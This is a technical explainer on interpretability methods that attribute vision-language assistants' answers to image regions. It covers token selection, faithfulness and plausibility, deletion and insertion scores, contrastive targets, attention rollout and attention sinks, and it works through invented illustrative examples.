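# Attributing the answers of vision-language assistants to regions of the image

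## How an image becomes words, and what attribution asks

A vision-language assistant is a language model that takes an image and text as input and answers in free text. Researchers most often study the internals of the LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL families, since anyone can download their weights. An attribution method scores each part of the image by how much it contributed to chosen words of an answer. Arranged by position in the image, these scores form a region map, usually shown as a coloured overlay, with red over the dog for the word "dog", for example. What the overlay can mean depends on how the image is passed to the language model.

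### From pixels to image tokens

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because it is simple and attribution researchers often test on it. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original LLaVA, which connected two existing networks, the image encoder of CLIP (a system trained to match pictures with captions) and the chat model Vicuna. A single learned matrix carried vectors from the encoder to the chat model. LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), keeps this design but replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and takes in images of 336 by 336 pixels.

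The encoder cuts the picture into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 square patches, each 14 pixels on a side. Each patch starts as 588 raw numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours) and becomes a vector of 1,024 numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, where each patch can take in information from every other. LLaVA-1.5 takes the vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer, according to Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation page. The two-layer network, called the projector, maps each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, according to *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). The language model's word vectors are the same length. The projector's 576 output vectors, one for each patch, are the image tokens.

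A token shares its patch's grid position, but by the time it leaves the encoder it may carry information from anywhere in the picture. A photograph that isn't square also has to be made square first. Hugging Face notes that matching the original code requires padding, so some image tokens stand for blank bars. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a crop instead, so anyone drawing an attribution map should check which method their code uses. Other assistants lay out their tokens differently, with up to 2,880 per image in the LLaVA-NeXT configuration that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) uses.

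### From image tokens to words

The language model, or decoder, receives a single sequence: a marker that opens the user's turn, the 576 image tokens, the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. It then processes image and text tokens in the same way. *ViCA* (2026) reports that the decoder in the 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Neo and colleagues report that the decoder contains more than 95% of the assistant's parameters.

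At every position in the sequence the decoder keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state, and each layer adds two things to it:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of self-attention, and $f_i^l$ is the output of a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Each attention head computes positive weights that sum to one over the positions available to it, then takes the weighted sum of vectors from those positions. Only self-attention moves information between positions in the decoder, so anything the image contributes to a word must pass through it, possibly by way of other positions.

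A causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and the positions before it. In the standard LLaVA-1.5 prompt, the image comes before the question, so the hidden states of the 576 image tokens cannot depend on the question at any layer. Any selection of what matters for the question happens later, at the question and answer positions.

To write a word, the decoder converts the final hidden state at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each of about 32,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The decoder picks a token, appends it to the sequence, and repeats. In their evaluations, Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Researchers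 mostly work with logarithms, because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the answer.

### The attribution question

In an invented example, a photograph shows a dog lying on a sofa, with a small side table next to the sofa and a bare wall behind. The assistant captions the photograph "a dog on a sofa beside a lamp", although there is no lamp in it.

To produce the word "sofa", the decoder computed $p(\text{sofa} \mid \text{image}, \text{prompt}, \text{"a dog on a"})$, and attribution is meant to identify which image tokens, or which pixels, raised that probability. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) poses this question for one chosen word or for several at once. The quantity being explained is called the target. It can be a logit, a probability, a log-probability or a sum of these over an answer, and the choice can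 change the attribution map. Saying that a region raised the probability also requires a comparison with the probability when something else takes the region's place, commonly a grey square, a blur or an average image token.

The question is simpler for an image classifier. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) explained networks that take in a picture and return the probability of a label such as "goldfish". The picture is the only input, so any evidence for the goldfish has to be in it. They noted that the same method could explain a captioning model's next-word probabilities. This is formally true, but a captioning model also uses the words it has already written. After "a dog on a", a model trained on many captions would give "sofa" a fair probability even without a picture. This influence of the text alone is called the language prior, and it can be strong. In *Where do Large Vision-Language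 Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) blurred the entire picture and scored LLaVA-1.5's original answers again. On MMVP, a benchmark of 300 questions about images that CLIP has trouble telling apart, the probability of the answer fell by less than 30% in a quarter of the cases.

Earlier words also contaminate the maps of later ones. In an example from *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025), the map for "fork" highlights regions that belong to "plate", a word the assistant had already written. A classifier doesn't have this problem because it doesn't write a sequence of words. It also doesn't require anyone to decide which of, say, twenty output words is worth explaining.

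To compare a word's probability across altered versions of an image, researchers must keep the answer the same. If the assistant generates a new answer for each version, the word may change. For example, Xing and colleagues show that when an image of a painting is fully blurred, LLaVA-1.5 changes its answer about the artist from Leonardo da Vinci to Van Gogh. Researchers therefore use teacher forcing, in which they feed the original answer back into the model after the altered image and the question, then read off the probability of each of the answer's tokens in a single pass.

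Teacher forcing can hide indirect effects of the image, though. If the experimenter blanks out the dog, the caption still begins "a dog", because the experimenter has supplied those words. If the dog affected "sofa" only through the word "dog", the test on "sofa" will miss that effect. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates an image token's direct contribution to a word from its contribution through the words written in between. The difference may be small for a short caption, but probably not for an answer that follows a page of written reasoning.

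### Reading, dependence and location

People take region maps to show several things that needn't agree.

One question in attribution is where the model read information. At the position where the model produces "sofa", its attention heads assign weights to the 576 image tokens, and these weights can be plotted directly over the image. But later layers can cancel out the vector a head retrieves, so a large weight doesn't establish that the word depended on that token.

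Another question is what the output depended on. It depended on a region if altering that region, while holding everything else fixed, changes the probability of "sofa".

The third is where the sofa is, which a person can outline on the photograph without running the model. Grading maps against such outlines is convenient because datasets of outlined objects already exist, but it can penalize a map that is correct about the model. Petsiuk and colleagues raised this objection with the example of a car on a road. If a classifier reports "car" partly because of the road, a map that marks the road is correct about the classifier but loses points for marking pixels outside the box around the car. The same mismatch occurs in assistants. Xing and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 counting questions, and their examples include a right answer that rested on irrelevant parts of the picture and a wrong answer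 that rested on the relevant part.

The standard terms for judging explanations come from research on text models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A region map is therefore plausible if it matches what a person would point to, and faithful if it matches what the output depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree,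 because every explanation simplifies and a counterexample will always turn up.

Yuan and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which an attribution is faithful if removing the higher-ranked tokens makes the likelihood of the response drop faster. Faithfulness in this sense can be measured, but it is defined by one particular test, so the definition inherits any defect in that test.

The word "lamp" can have a faithful map but not a plausible one, because the image contains no lamp to outline and so no correct region for a map to match. A faithful map might mark the side table, if the table made "lamp" more likely, or it might be close to empty, if the model produced "lamp" almost entirely from the preceding words "sofa beside a".

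### Necessity, sufficiency and the two standard scores

"Depended on" is itself ambiguous. A region can be necessary, in that the answer breaks without it, or sufficient, in that the region alone supports the answer. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives exact definitions. Let $f$ be the target with the full picture, $f_S$ the target when only the regions in $S$ remain, $f_{\setminus S}$ the target when everything except $S$ remains, and $f_\emptyset$ the target when nothing remains. In each case uninformative content fills the gaps, and the target is an average if that content is random. Then, for a tolerance $\epsilon$,

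$$S \text{ is sufficient if } |f - f_S| \le \epsilon, \qquad S \text{ is necessary if } |f_{\setminus S} - f_\emptyset| \le \epsilon.$$

For $S$ to be necessary in this sense, removing it must lower the target to about its no-picture level, and a smaller drop isn't enough.

Neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. If the dog's head alone is enough for the word "dog", and so is its body, then each is sufficient but neither is necessary, because removing one leaves the other. If the word needs both at once, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) interprets the maps for a picture of an English springer as showing that the body is necessary for the class and the head is sufficient. These two claims are hard to reconcile under the strict definitions. If the head is sufficient, the class should survive the removal of the body, unless the background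 somehow interferes. Necessity and sufficiency therefore work better here as matters of degree.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two usual scores for region maps, which follow the same division. For the deletion score, they remove regions in order of their value on the map, highest first, and plot the target as it falls. If the map is good, the regions that matter are removed early, so the curve drops quickly and the area under it is small. For the insertion score, they start from an empty or blurred picture and restore regions in the same order. A good map makes this curve rise quickly, so a large area is better.

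In this example, the invented photograph has four regions, which a map for "sofa" ranks in the order sofa, dog, side table, wall. The probabilities below are also made up. The example uses teacher forcing throughout and the same grey fill for both tests.

| Regions removed or restored so far | Probability of "sofa", deletion | Probability of "sofa", insertion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.10 |
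| sofa | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| sofa, dog | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| sofa, dog, side table | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| all four | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis. Averaging the values at the two ends of each step and adding up the areas gives a deletion score of (0.55 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10) × 0.25, or about 0.26. The insertion score is (0.35 + 0.65 + 0.75 + 0.80) × 0.25, or about 0.64. A map that ranked the regions in reverse order would get 0.64 for deletion and 0.26 for insertion. The 0.10 that remains with the picture gone is the language prior, and no ranking of regions can remove it.

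In the table, the sofa alone brings the probability to 0.60, which is 0.20 below the full value. Without the sofa, the probability is 0.30, which is 0.20 above the floor. The sofa is therefore both sufficient and necessary at a tolerance of 0.20, but neither at 0.10. The sofa and the dog together are both sufficient and necessary at 0.10.

These numbers are simpler than real ones because each region in this example contributes a fixed amount regardless of what else is visible. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this independence as an assumption behind heat maps in general, though they don't endorse it. It fails for the dog's head and body. When regions can substitute for each other or depend on each other, a single score per region cannot show this, and a map that does well on one test may do badly on the other.

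Chen and colleagues measured this on captions generated by Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Their method searches for regions that score well on the sum of two terms, one rewarding sufficiency and the other necessity, and they tested it with each term removed. Without the necessity term, the insertion score stayed at 0.70, but the deletion score worsened from 0.46 to 0.53. Without the sufficiency term, the deletion score stayed at 0.46, but the insertion score fell from 0.70 to 0.62.

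In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues measured location separately from dependence. They used the pointing game, which counts a hit when the map's highest point falls inside the annotated box around the named object. For object words in LLaVA-1.5's captions, two earlier gradient-based methods, LLaVA-CAM and iGOS++, had similar insertion scores (0.406 and 0.409) and deletion scores (0.40 and 0.38), but their hit rates were 25% and 66%. Chen and colleagues say some of the iGOS++ hits occurred because its maps spread over too much of the picture. Even so, the hit rates alone would suggest a much larger gap in faithfulness than the insertion and deletion tests found.

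## Choosing which words of the answer to explain

Before any attribution method can run, someone has to choose which words of the answer to explain, and a bad choice can spoil the map even if the method is good. For the caption "a dog on a sofa beside a lamp", the maps for "dog" and "sofa" should differ. A map for the whole caption mixes them with whatever the image contributed to "on" and "beside".

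### From one token to a whole answer

The smallest target for an explanation is one token, but tokenizers split many words into several tokens. In the painting example from Xing and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci." They compared each token's probability under the real picture and under a fully blurred one. The probabilities of "ardo", "da", "V" and "inci" hardly changed, because the text alone is enough to complete the name after "Leon". The probabilities of "painting", "was", "by" and the punctuation also hardly changed, because these tokens follow from the grammar and the context.

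A map for "inci" would therefore have almost no effect from the image to divide among regions, and any pattern in it would be mostly noise. The first piece of a name is a better target, but it can be ambiguous. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports that when researchers convert the image tokens over a suitcase into vocabulary entries, they can get fragments such as "suit" and "lug". "Suit" can also mean a piece of clothing, so a map for that fragment alone doesn't show why the assistant wrote "suitcase".

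Methods that compare probabilities can simply add up the log-probabilities of a word's pieces. The sum is the log-probability of the whole word, and the later pieces do little harm because their log-probabilities barely change. A method that explains one token at a time has to choose a piece. *AnswerMap* (2026) compares its own maps with those of one such method, the token activation map, and counts whichever piece of an object's name scores best. This favors the token activation map, and nobody could do it for a new answer without a reference to score the pieces against.

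Phrases and sentences work the same way. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, studied assistants that write out their reasoning before they answer, and their target is a span of text such as one reasoning step. They block the model's access to a region $R_k$, measure how far the log-probability of each token drops, and add up the drops over the span $S$:

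$$\Delta_k(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \big[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x \text{ without } R_k,\, y_{<t})\big]$$

Here $x$ is the image and question, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $y_t$. Under teacher forcing, this sum equals the log of the ratio of the span's probability with the region to its probability without it. Opposite effects can cancel in the sum. If a region raises the log-probability of "red" by 1 and lowers that of "car" by 1, its score for "red car" is zero.

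### Selecting the words that depend on the image

Xing and colleagues wanted one map for a whole free-text answer, without the words that the image hardly affects. They start from the log-likelihood ratio of each token $a_t$, given the question $Q$, the real image $I$ and the blurred image $\tilde I$:

$$\text{LLR}_t = \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, I, Q) - \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, \tilde I, Q)$$

One teacher-forced pass with each image gives the ratios for every token, and they add up to the ratio for the whole answer. The rule keeps the tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, leaving out the first token of the answer. The target $f$ is the summed log-probability of the tokens that remain:

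$$\mathcal{K} = \{a_t : \text{LLR}_t > \alpha,\ t \neq 1\}, \qquad f = \sum_{a_t \in \mathcal{K}} \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t})$$

The method then recomputes $f$ for each altered version of the picture. It treats the first token differently because that token often sets the form of the sentence. With the painting blurred, LLaVA-1.5 began its answer with "The image" instead of "Yes". "Yes" therefore loses a lot of probability under the blur, although it does not identify the painter.

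With invented probabilities for the dog caption, natural logarithms and a threshold of 1, the rule works like this:

| Token | Probability, real image | Probability, blurred image | LLR | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (first token) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.39 | no, first token |
| dog | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 | yes |
| on | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.18 | no |
| sofa | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 | yes |
| lamp | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 | no |

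"Dog" is 18 times as probable with the picture as without it, while "on" is only 1.2 times as probable. If the rule keeps only "dog" and "sofa", the target is log 0.90 + log 0.80 = −0.33 with the full picture and −5.30 with the blurred one. A map has to account for this difference.

Xing and colleagues don't state the threshold they used, which makes their rule harder to reproduce. But the rule measures dependence on the image directly, which is an advantage over a fixed list of words to ignore. If someone asks whether a cat is on or under a table, the answer is a preposition, and a list of grammatical words to ignore would exclude it.

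The rule also drops "lamp" in this example. That is reasonable for a map of the image regions the whole caption depends on, but someone who wants to know what led the model to write "lamp" would have to choose that word as the target by hand. Xing and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their method may not produce a useful map when the target hardly differs between the real and the blurred image.

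### How much selection buys

Xing and colleagues compared the rule with two other targets on LLaVA-1.5, the joint probability of the whole answer and the keywords that an off-the-shelf extractor found in it. They made all the maps by optimising a mask over the image. Besides MMVP, they used MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions that most models fail without the image, and CV-Bench, which has 2,638 vision-centred questions. Each cell below gives the deletion score (lower is better), then the insertion score (higher is better).

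| Benchmark | Selected tokens | Joint probability | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 0.366 / 0.811 | 0.403 / 0.784 | 0.367 / 0.809 |
| MMStar | 0.292 / 0.953 | 0.286 / 0.906 | 0.302 / 0.931 |
| CV-Bench | 0.402 / 0.965 | 0.409 / 0.967 | 0.402 / 0.899 |

Selection does best in three of the six comparisons and ties with keywords in a fourth. Joint probability does best in the other two, by tiny margins. The largest gain from selection is 0.047 over joint probability and 0.066 over keywords, and on MMVP keywords do almost as well. The choice of what filled the gaps in the image mattered much more than the choice of words to explain. When Xing and colleagues replaced the blurred baseline with a blank one, the MMVP insertion score fell from 0.811 to 0.644.

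Even these small gains are hard to interpret. Xing and colleagues don't specify whether they scored each variant on its own target or all three on the selected tokens. Scores on separate targets would be hard to compare, and a shared target would favour the variant that was optimised for it. Before scoring, the researchers also discarded the questions that the models could answer about as confidently without the image, keeping 34% to 47% of each benchmark.

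Choosing which words to explain should bring only small gains, because the probability of most filler words hardly depends on which regions are visible. These words add nearly the same amount to the target in every case, so they have little influence on which regions look important.

When a method draws one map per token and then combines the maps, words like "as" still affect the result. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) rescales every token's map to the same range before adding the maps up, so without weights, the map for "as" would count as much as the map for "dog". It therefore weights each token using gradients, which measure how sharply the token's score responds to small changes inside the model. The weight is the strongest gradient on the image minus the strongest gradient on the text, or zero if the text gradient is larger.

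They tested the weights with LLaVA-1.5 on template sentences of the form "I see a … as well as a …", where they knew which words were filler. Weighting the tokens raised the share of the map inside the objects' outlines from 45% to 92.5%. This share measures where the map falls, not whether the answer depends on those regions, and real answers rarely separate so neatly into objects and filler. The effect is still far larger than any in the comparison by Xing and colleagues, probably because of the rescaling.

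*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) also adds up weighted token maps, but it weights each token by the model's confidence in it and its relevance to the question. Unlike methods that remove function words, it keeps them in the sum because, Shen argues, they matter a great deal to the prediction and often give clean maps. In tests on Qwen2.5-VL 32B, removing both weights lowered the rank correlation between the maps and records of where people looked from 0.250 to 0.182.

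That is evidence of plausibility, and confidence seems an odd guide to faithfulness. If the model is nearly certain of "by" and less certain of a noun, "by" gets more weight, even if the image did not influence it. Confidence weighting can also hide mistakes. In one of Shen's examples, the assistant lists noodles among dishes that contain none. The model had little confidence in "noodles", so the word barely affects the map for the whole answer.

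### When one comparison misleads

Chen and colleagues object to judging a word's dependence on the image by comparing only the full picture with no picture, because the word's probability may rise and then fall as regions appear one by one. Suppose an assistant gives "cup" a probability of 0.40 with the picture blurred, 0.90 once the handle is visible, and 0.42 once the soil and leaves show that the object is a plant pot. The log-likelihood ratio is 0.05, so the selection rule would treat "cup" as independent of the image, even though the handle raises its probability sharply and the soil and leaves lower it almost as much. Chen and colleagues instead track the probability as each region appears, a measure that belongs with methods for separating image evidence from language priors.

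The EAGLE paper also argues that its method doesn't need token selection. EAGLE searches for regions that change the summed probability of the chosen tokens, so a token whose probability stays constant can't affect the search. This holds for tokens whose probability is exactly constant, but those whose probability changes slightly will still add some noise.

Chen and colleagues do, however, select tokens for grading. They report one set of scores for all the tokens of an answer and another for "sensitive tokens", whose values change by more than 0.2 when they mask the entire image. They call these values logits, but their scores use probabilities, so the 0.2 is probably a difference in probability. The selection test is the same full-versus-empty comparison that they criticise, and "cup" would fail it too.

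The two selection rules can also disagree. A token whose probability goes from 0.01 to 0.10 has a log-likelihood ratio of 2.30 but falls short of the 0.2 cutoff. A token whose probability goes from 0.60 to 0.85 passes the cutoff with a ratio of only 0.35.

The choice of tokens strongly affected the scores. On LLaVA-1.5's captions, EAGLE's insertion score beat the best competing method's by 0.067 with all tokens and by 0.122 with only the sensitive ones. On MMVP answers, restricting the score to sensitive tokens widened the lead from 0.020 to 0.079. EAGLE's deletion score on the captions was 0.46 for all tokens and 0.28 for the sensitive ones, because filler words keep the deletion curve high no matter which regions are removed. Deletion scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both were computed on the same kind of tokens.

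### One answer rather than another

Even for a yes/no question, where the first token usually settles the answer, explaining why the model said "yes" can give a different map from explaining why it said "yes" rather than "no". Suppose removing region A lowers the logits of both words by 2, perhaps because the region only makes a one-word answer more likely, while removing region B lowers the "yes" logit by 0.5 and raises the "no" logit by 1.5. If the target is the "yes" logit, A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, but if the target is the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit, A scores 0 and B scores 2.

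Probabilities behave differently from logits here, because the softmax makes words compete. For a word $w$ with logit $z_w$, the gradient of its log-probability is

$$\nabla \log p_w = \nabla z_w - \sum_{v} p_v \nabla z_v$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. A log-probability is thus already a contrast between the word and its average alternative, with likelier alternatives counting for more. When "yes" and "no" share nearly all the probability, the probability of "yes" depends only on the difference between their logits, and both targets rank single regions in the same order. An explicit contrast matters most for methods that start from a raw logit.

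Studies of yes/no answers in assistants commonly use such a contrast. *AnswerMap* uses the probability of "yes" normalised against "no" alone. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, use the logit difference, taking the highest-scoring spelling of each word so that the score isn't divided between "Yes" and "yes". They asked three assistants about colours, materials and states that the objects in the pictures didn't have. In all 10,791 cases, the sign of the difference matched the assistant's answer, so the sign reliably indicates the decision for questions like these.

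Contrasts become more informative when there are more than two possible words. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) asked why GPT-2, a text-only model, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard methods tend to credit the last word, "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". Yin and Neubig instead explain the score of "barking" minus the score of an alternative word, which they call the foil. With "crying" as the foil, the credit goes to "dog", and with "walking" it goes to "stop".

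For the version that erases one input token $x_i$ at a time, with target $y_t$, foil $y_f$ and model output $q$, their score is

$$S^*(x_i) = \big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

They tested the idea on pairs of sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammar. Contrastive scores identified that word better overall than ordinary scores, which didn't always beat random ones. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about text classifiers, that an input feature is useful for one label against a particular alternative.

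The formula applies unchanged to image regions. A map for "sofa" rather than "bed" might mark the armrests, while a map for "sofa" rather than "floor" might mark where the dog's body meets the cushion. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) comes close to this with pictures that contradict facts stored in the model. It takes gradients from the logit of either the factual word or the word that fits the picture, which gives one map for each word but not a map of the difference.

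### Explaining a wrong answer

If an assistant wrongly answers "Yes" to "Is there a lamp?", one could explain either the "Yes" it gave or the "No" it should have given. On RePOPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is in the picture, Chen and colleagues compute the map for the correct word to find the regions that would support the right answer. When the two words share nearly all the probability, whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount, so the two maps contain the same information with opposite signs. The maps can still look very different because many overlays show only positive scores.

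Explaining a mistake in a free-text answer first requires finding where it begins. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for text-only models. Four language models propose the earliest token at which an answer went wrong, and people check the proposals that at least two models agree on. The wrong token is then compared with a foil, the highest-ranked alternative that leads to a correct answer when substituted at that point. The wrong token's logit must also exceed the foil's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable.

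These conditions are hard to meet. Tan and colleagues found a clean pair in 41% of the failures on a mathematics benchmark, but in only 17% to 21% of those on three others, which covered coding, instruction following and multi-step tasks. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained even with a clean pair.

The invented lamp is a fairly easy case by this standard. The first wrong word in the caption is "lamp", and "table" would correct it, so the choice of "lamp" over "table" is a usable target. If there were no side table in the photograph, the first mistake might be "beside", and the correct alternative would be a full stop. It isn't obvious what a region map for the choice of "beside" over a full stop should look like.

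## Attention from the answer to image tokens

For a chosen target word, the region map that takes the least compute comes from the attention weights the decoder computed while predicting that word. A single ordinary run of the model produces all of these weights, without gradients or altered images.

### Making the map

In layer $l$, head $h$ compares a query vector $q_i$ at position $i$ with a key vector $k_j$ at every position $j$ up to $i$, and converts the comparisons into weights:

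$$\alpha^{l,h}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. These weights form a table with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it can read from. To map "sofa" in "a dog on a sofa", take the row of the second "a", because the decoder predicts "sofa" at that position. The row of "sofa" itself belongs to the prediction of the next word. Then keep the 576 columns of the image tokens, drop the text columns, reshape the row into a 24 by 24 grid and enlarge it to the size of the picture.

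That gives one map for one head. LLaVA-1.5 7B has 1,024 heads in all, so someone has to average their maps or choose among them. For a chosen set of heads $\mathcal{H}$, the averaged score of image token $j$ is

$$M_j = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{(l,h) \in \mathcal{H}} \alpha^{l,h}_{i,j}$$

Plotting code often rescales the attention map to fill the full colour range. A head that puts 1% of its attention on the image then produces an overlay as vivid as that of a head that puts 60% there.

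The map also has no target in the sense of the previous sections. The decoder computes its attention weights before it scores the vocabulary, so the map is the same whether the next word is "sofa", "bed" or anything else. Weighting the attention by gradients is one way to make the map depend on the word.

Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024), in *LVLM-Interpret*, presented an early interactive tool for viewing such maps. It stores the attention weights while an assistant such as LLaVA answers in a chat window. The user can then select words of the answer and see their average attention to each image patch, for any head and layer, or select patches and see how strongly each word attended to them. The tool also draws gradient-based relevancy maps, which Ben Melech Stan and colleagues used to compare the image's influence with the text's. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 was shown a garbage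 truck and said its door was open or closed depending on which the question suggested. The relevancy scores were higher for the text than for the image. When they recoloured a man's shirt in another picture, the answer changed to match the new colour and the image scores were high.

The same tool also uses attention to estimate which image tokens an answer word depends on. For a word such as "yellow", it takes the 50 image tokens with the highest attention and uses the last layer's attention matrix to estimate which tokens still depend on each other when others are held fixed. From the resulting graph, it picks a smaller set of tokens whose removal should change the word. This prediction rests on attention alone, so it needs to be tested by masking those tokens.

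More recent toolkits cover more models. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes VLM-Lens, which extracts internal states from any layer of 16 base models and more than 30 variants.

### Rollout

A weight in layer 20 points to a position, and by layer 20 the hidden state at that position may contain information from many others. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Let $W^l$ be the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over heads. A layer adds its attention output to what was already there, so if $V^l$ holds the vectors at all positions, then roughly

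$$V^{l+1} = V^l + W^l V^l = (W^l + I)\,V^l$$

Rescaling so that each row sums to one gives $A^l = \tfrac{1}{2} W^l + \tfrac{1}{2} I$, and rollout multiplies these matrices through all $L$ layers:

$$\tilde{A} = A^L A^{L-1} \cdots A^1$$

The entry $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ is the sum, over all paths through the layers from input $j$ to position $i$, of the product of the weights along each path.

Rollout makes some strong assumptions. Averaging the heads treats them all alike, and weighting attention and the existing hidden state by one half each assumes that they matter equally in every layer. Rollout also ignores the feed-forward networks and the content of the vectors that attention carries, so a large attention weight counts in full even when its vector contributes almost nothing. Because of these limits, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words like "influence" only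 for the propagation that rollout encodes, not for how the hidden states actually evolve.

Rollout did well in its first test. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer network to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out input words one at a time to measure how much each one mattered. In the last layer, the rank correlation between attention and the effect of blanking was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. They also compared attention with input gradients on a sentiment classifier built on a pretrained model, and both correlations were close to zero (0.09 and 0.13).

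The networks in these tests had no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour early tokens in a decoder. For example, suppose there are only two tokens. The first can attend only to itself, and the second divides its attention equally between them. The second row of $A$ is then (0.25, 0.75). After 32 such layers, rollout attributes only $0.75^{32}$, or about 0.01%, of the second token to itself and the rest to the first token, whatever the tokens contain. Abnar and Zuidema recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

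In its appendix, *AtMan* (2023) tests rollout on a generative vision-language model. Large artefacts appeared on the last two image patches instead of the first tokens, and the researchers suspected the causal mask. On a test of locating objects, rollout had an average recall of 1.3, compared with 13.7 for AtMan's own method, which changes the attention and measures the effect on the output. Like raw attention, rollout is not specific to a particular output. Even in image classifiers, it gives the same map whichever class scores highest (*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, 2026).

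### Attention sinks

Raw attention maps from assistants often have a few bright spots on blank wall or sky, and the spots stay in the same place when the word changes. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, traced them to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive large attention weights whatever the question. Text-only language models also have sinks, typically on punctuation and on the marker that opens the sequence.

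Sinks are easy to detect from their hidden states, because a few fixed dimensions take on enormous values. The dimensions depend on the language model. For LLaMA-2, on which LLaVA-1.5 7B is built, they are numbers 1415 and 2533 of 4,096. Kang and colleagues score a hidden state $x$ by the larger of the two, relative to the root mean square of all $D$ dimensions:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\, 2533\}} \frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D} \sum_{k=1}^{D} x[k]^2}}$$

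A token counts as a sink if $\phi(x) \ge 20$. At that threshold, a single dimension out of 4,096 accounts for about a tenth of the vector's squared length. Among image tokens with high attention, the values of $\phi$ fell into two distinct groups, so the exact cutoff probably matters little.

Kang and colleagues then blocked the text tokens' attention to the image sinks. Performance hardly changed, while blocking attention to the same number of random image tokens reduced it a great deal. Blocking the sinks has little effect because the vectors that heads retrieve from them are small, so even a large attention weight adds little to a head's output. When Kang and colleagues multiplied each vector by its attention weight and measured the length of the result, the sinks contributed much less than other image tokens. Why heads attend to sinks is less certain, but attention weights must sum to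 one, so a head with nothing to retrieve must still attend to some tokens.

The same researchers tried to use this idle attention. Their method first discards heads that put less than 0.2 of their attention on the image. From the rest, it selects heads that put most of their image attention on non-sink tokens. In each selected head, it takes 60% of the weight on all sinks, including text sinks, and distributes it among the non-sink image tokens in proportion to their existing weights. For example, if a head puts 0.5 on the opening marker, 0.3 on ordinary image tokens and 0.2 on ordinary text, the method moves 0.3 from the marker to the ordinary image tokens, which doubles the weight of each.

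For LLaVA-1.5 7B, this raised accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about scenes, from 62.0% to 63.5%, and the score on MMVP from 3.3 to 9.3. On VQAv2, another question-answering benchmark, the gain was just 0.1. When Kang and colleagues applied the same change to every head, the model could no longer produce answers, and its scores on three benchmarks fell to zero. The model evidently depends on the original attention of some heads, even where an attention map makes it look wasted.

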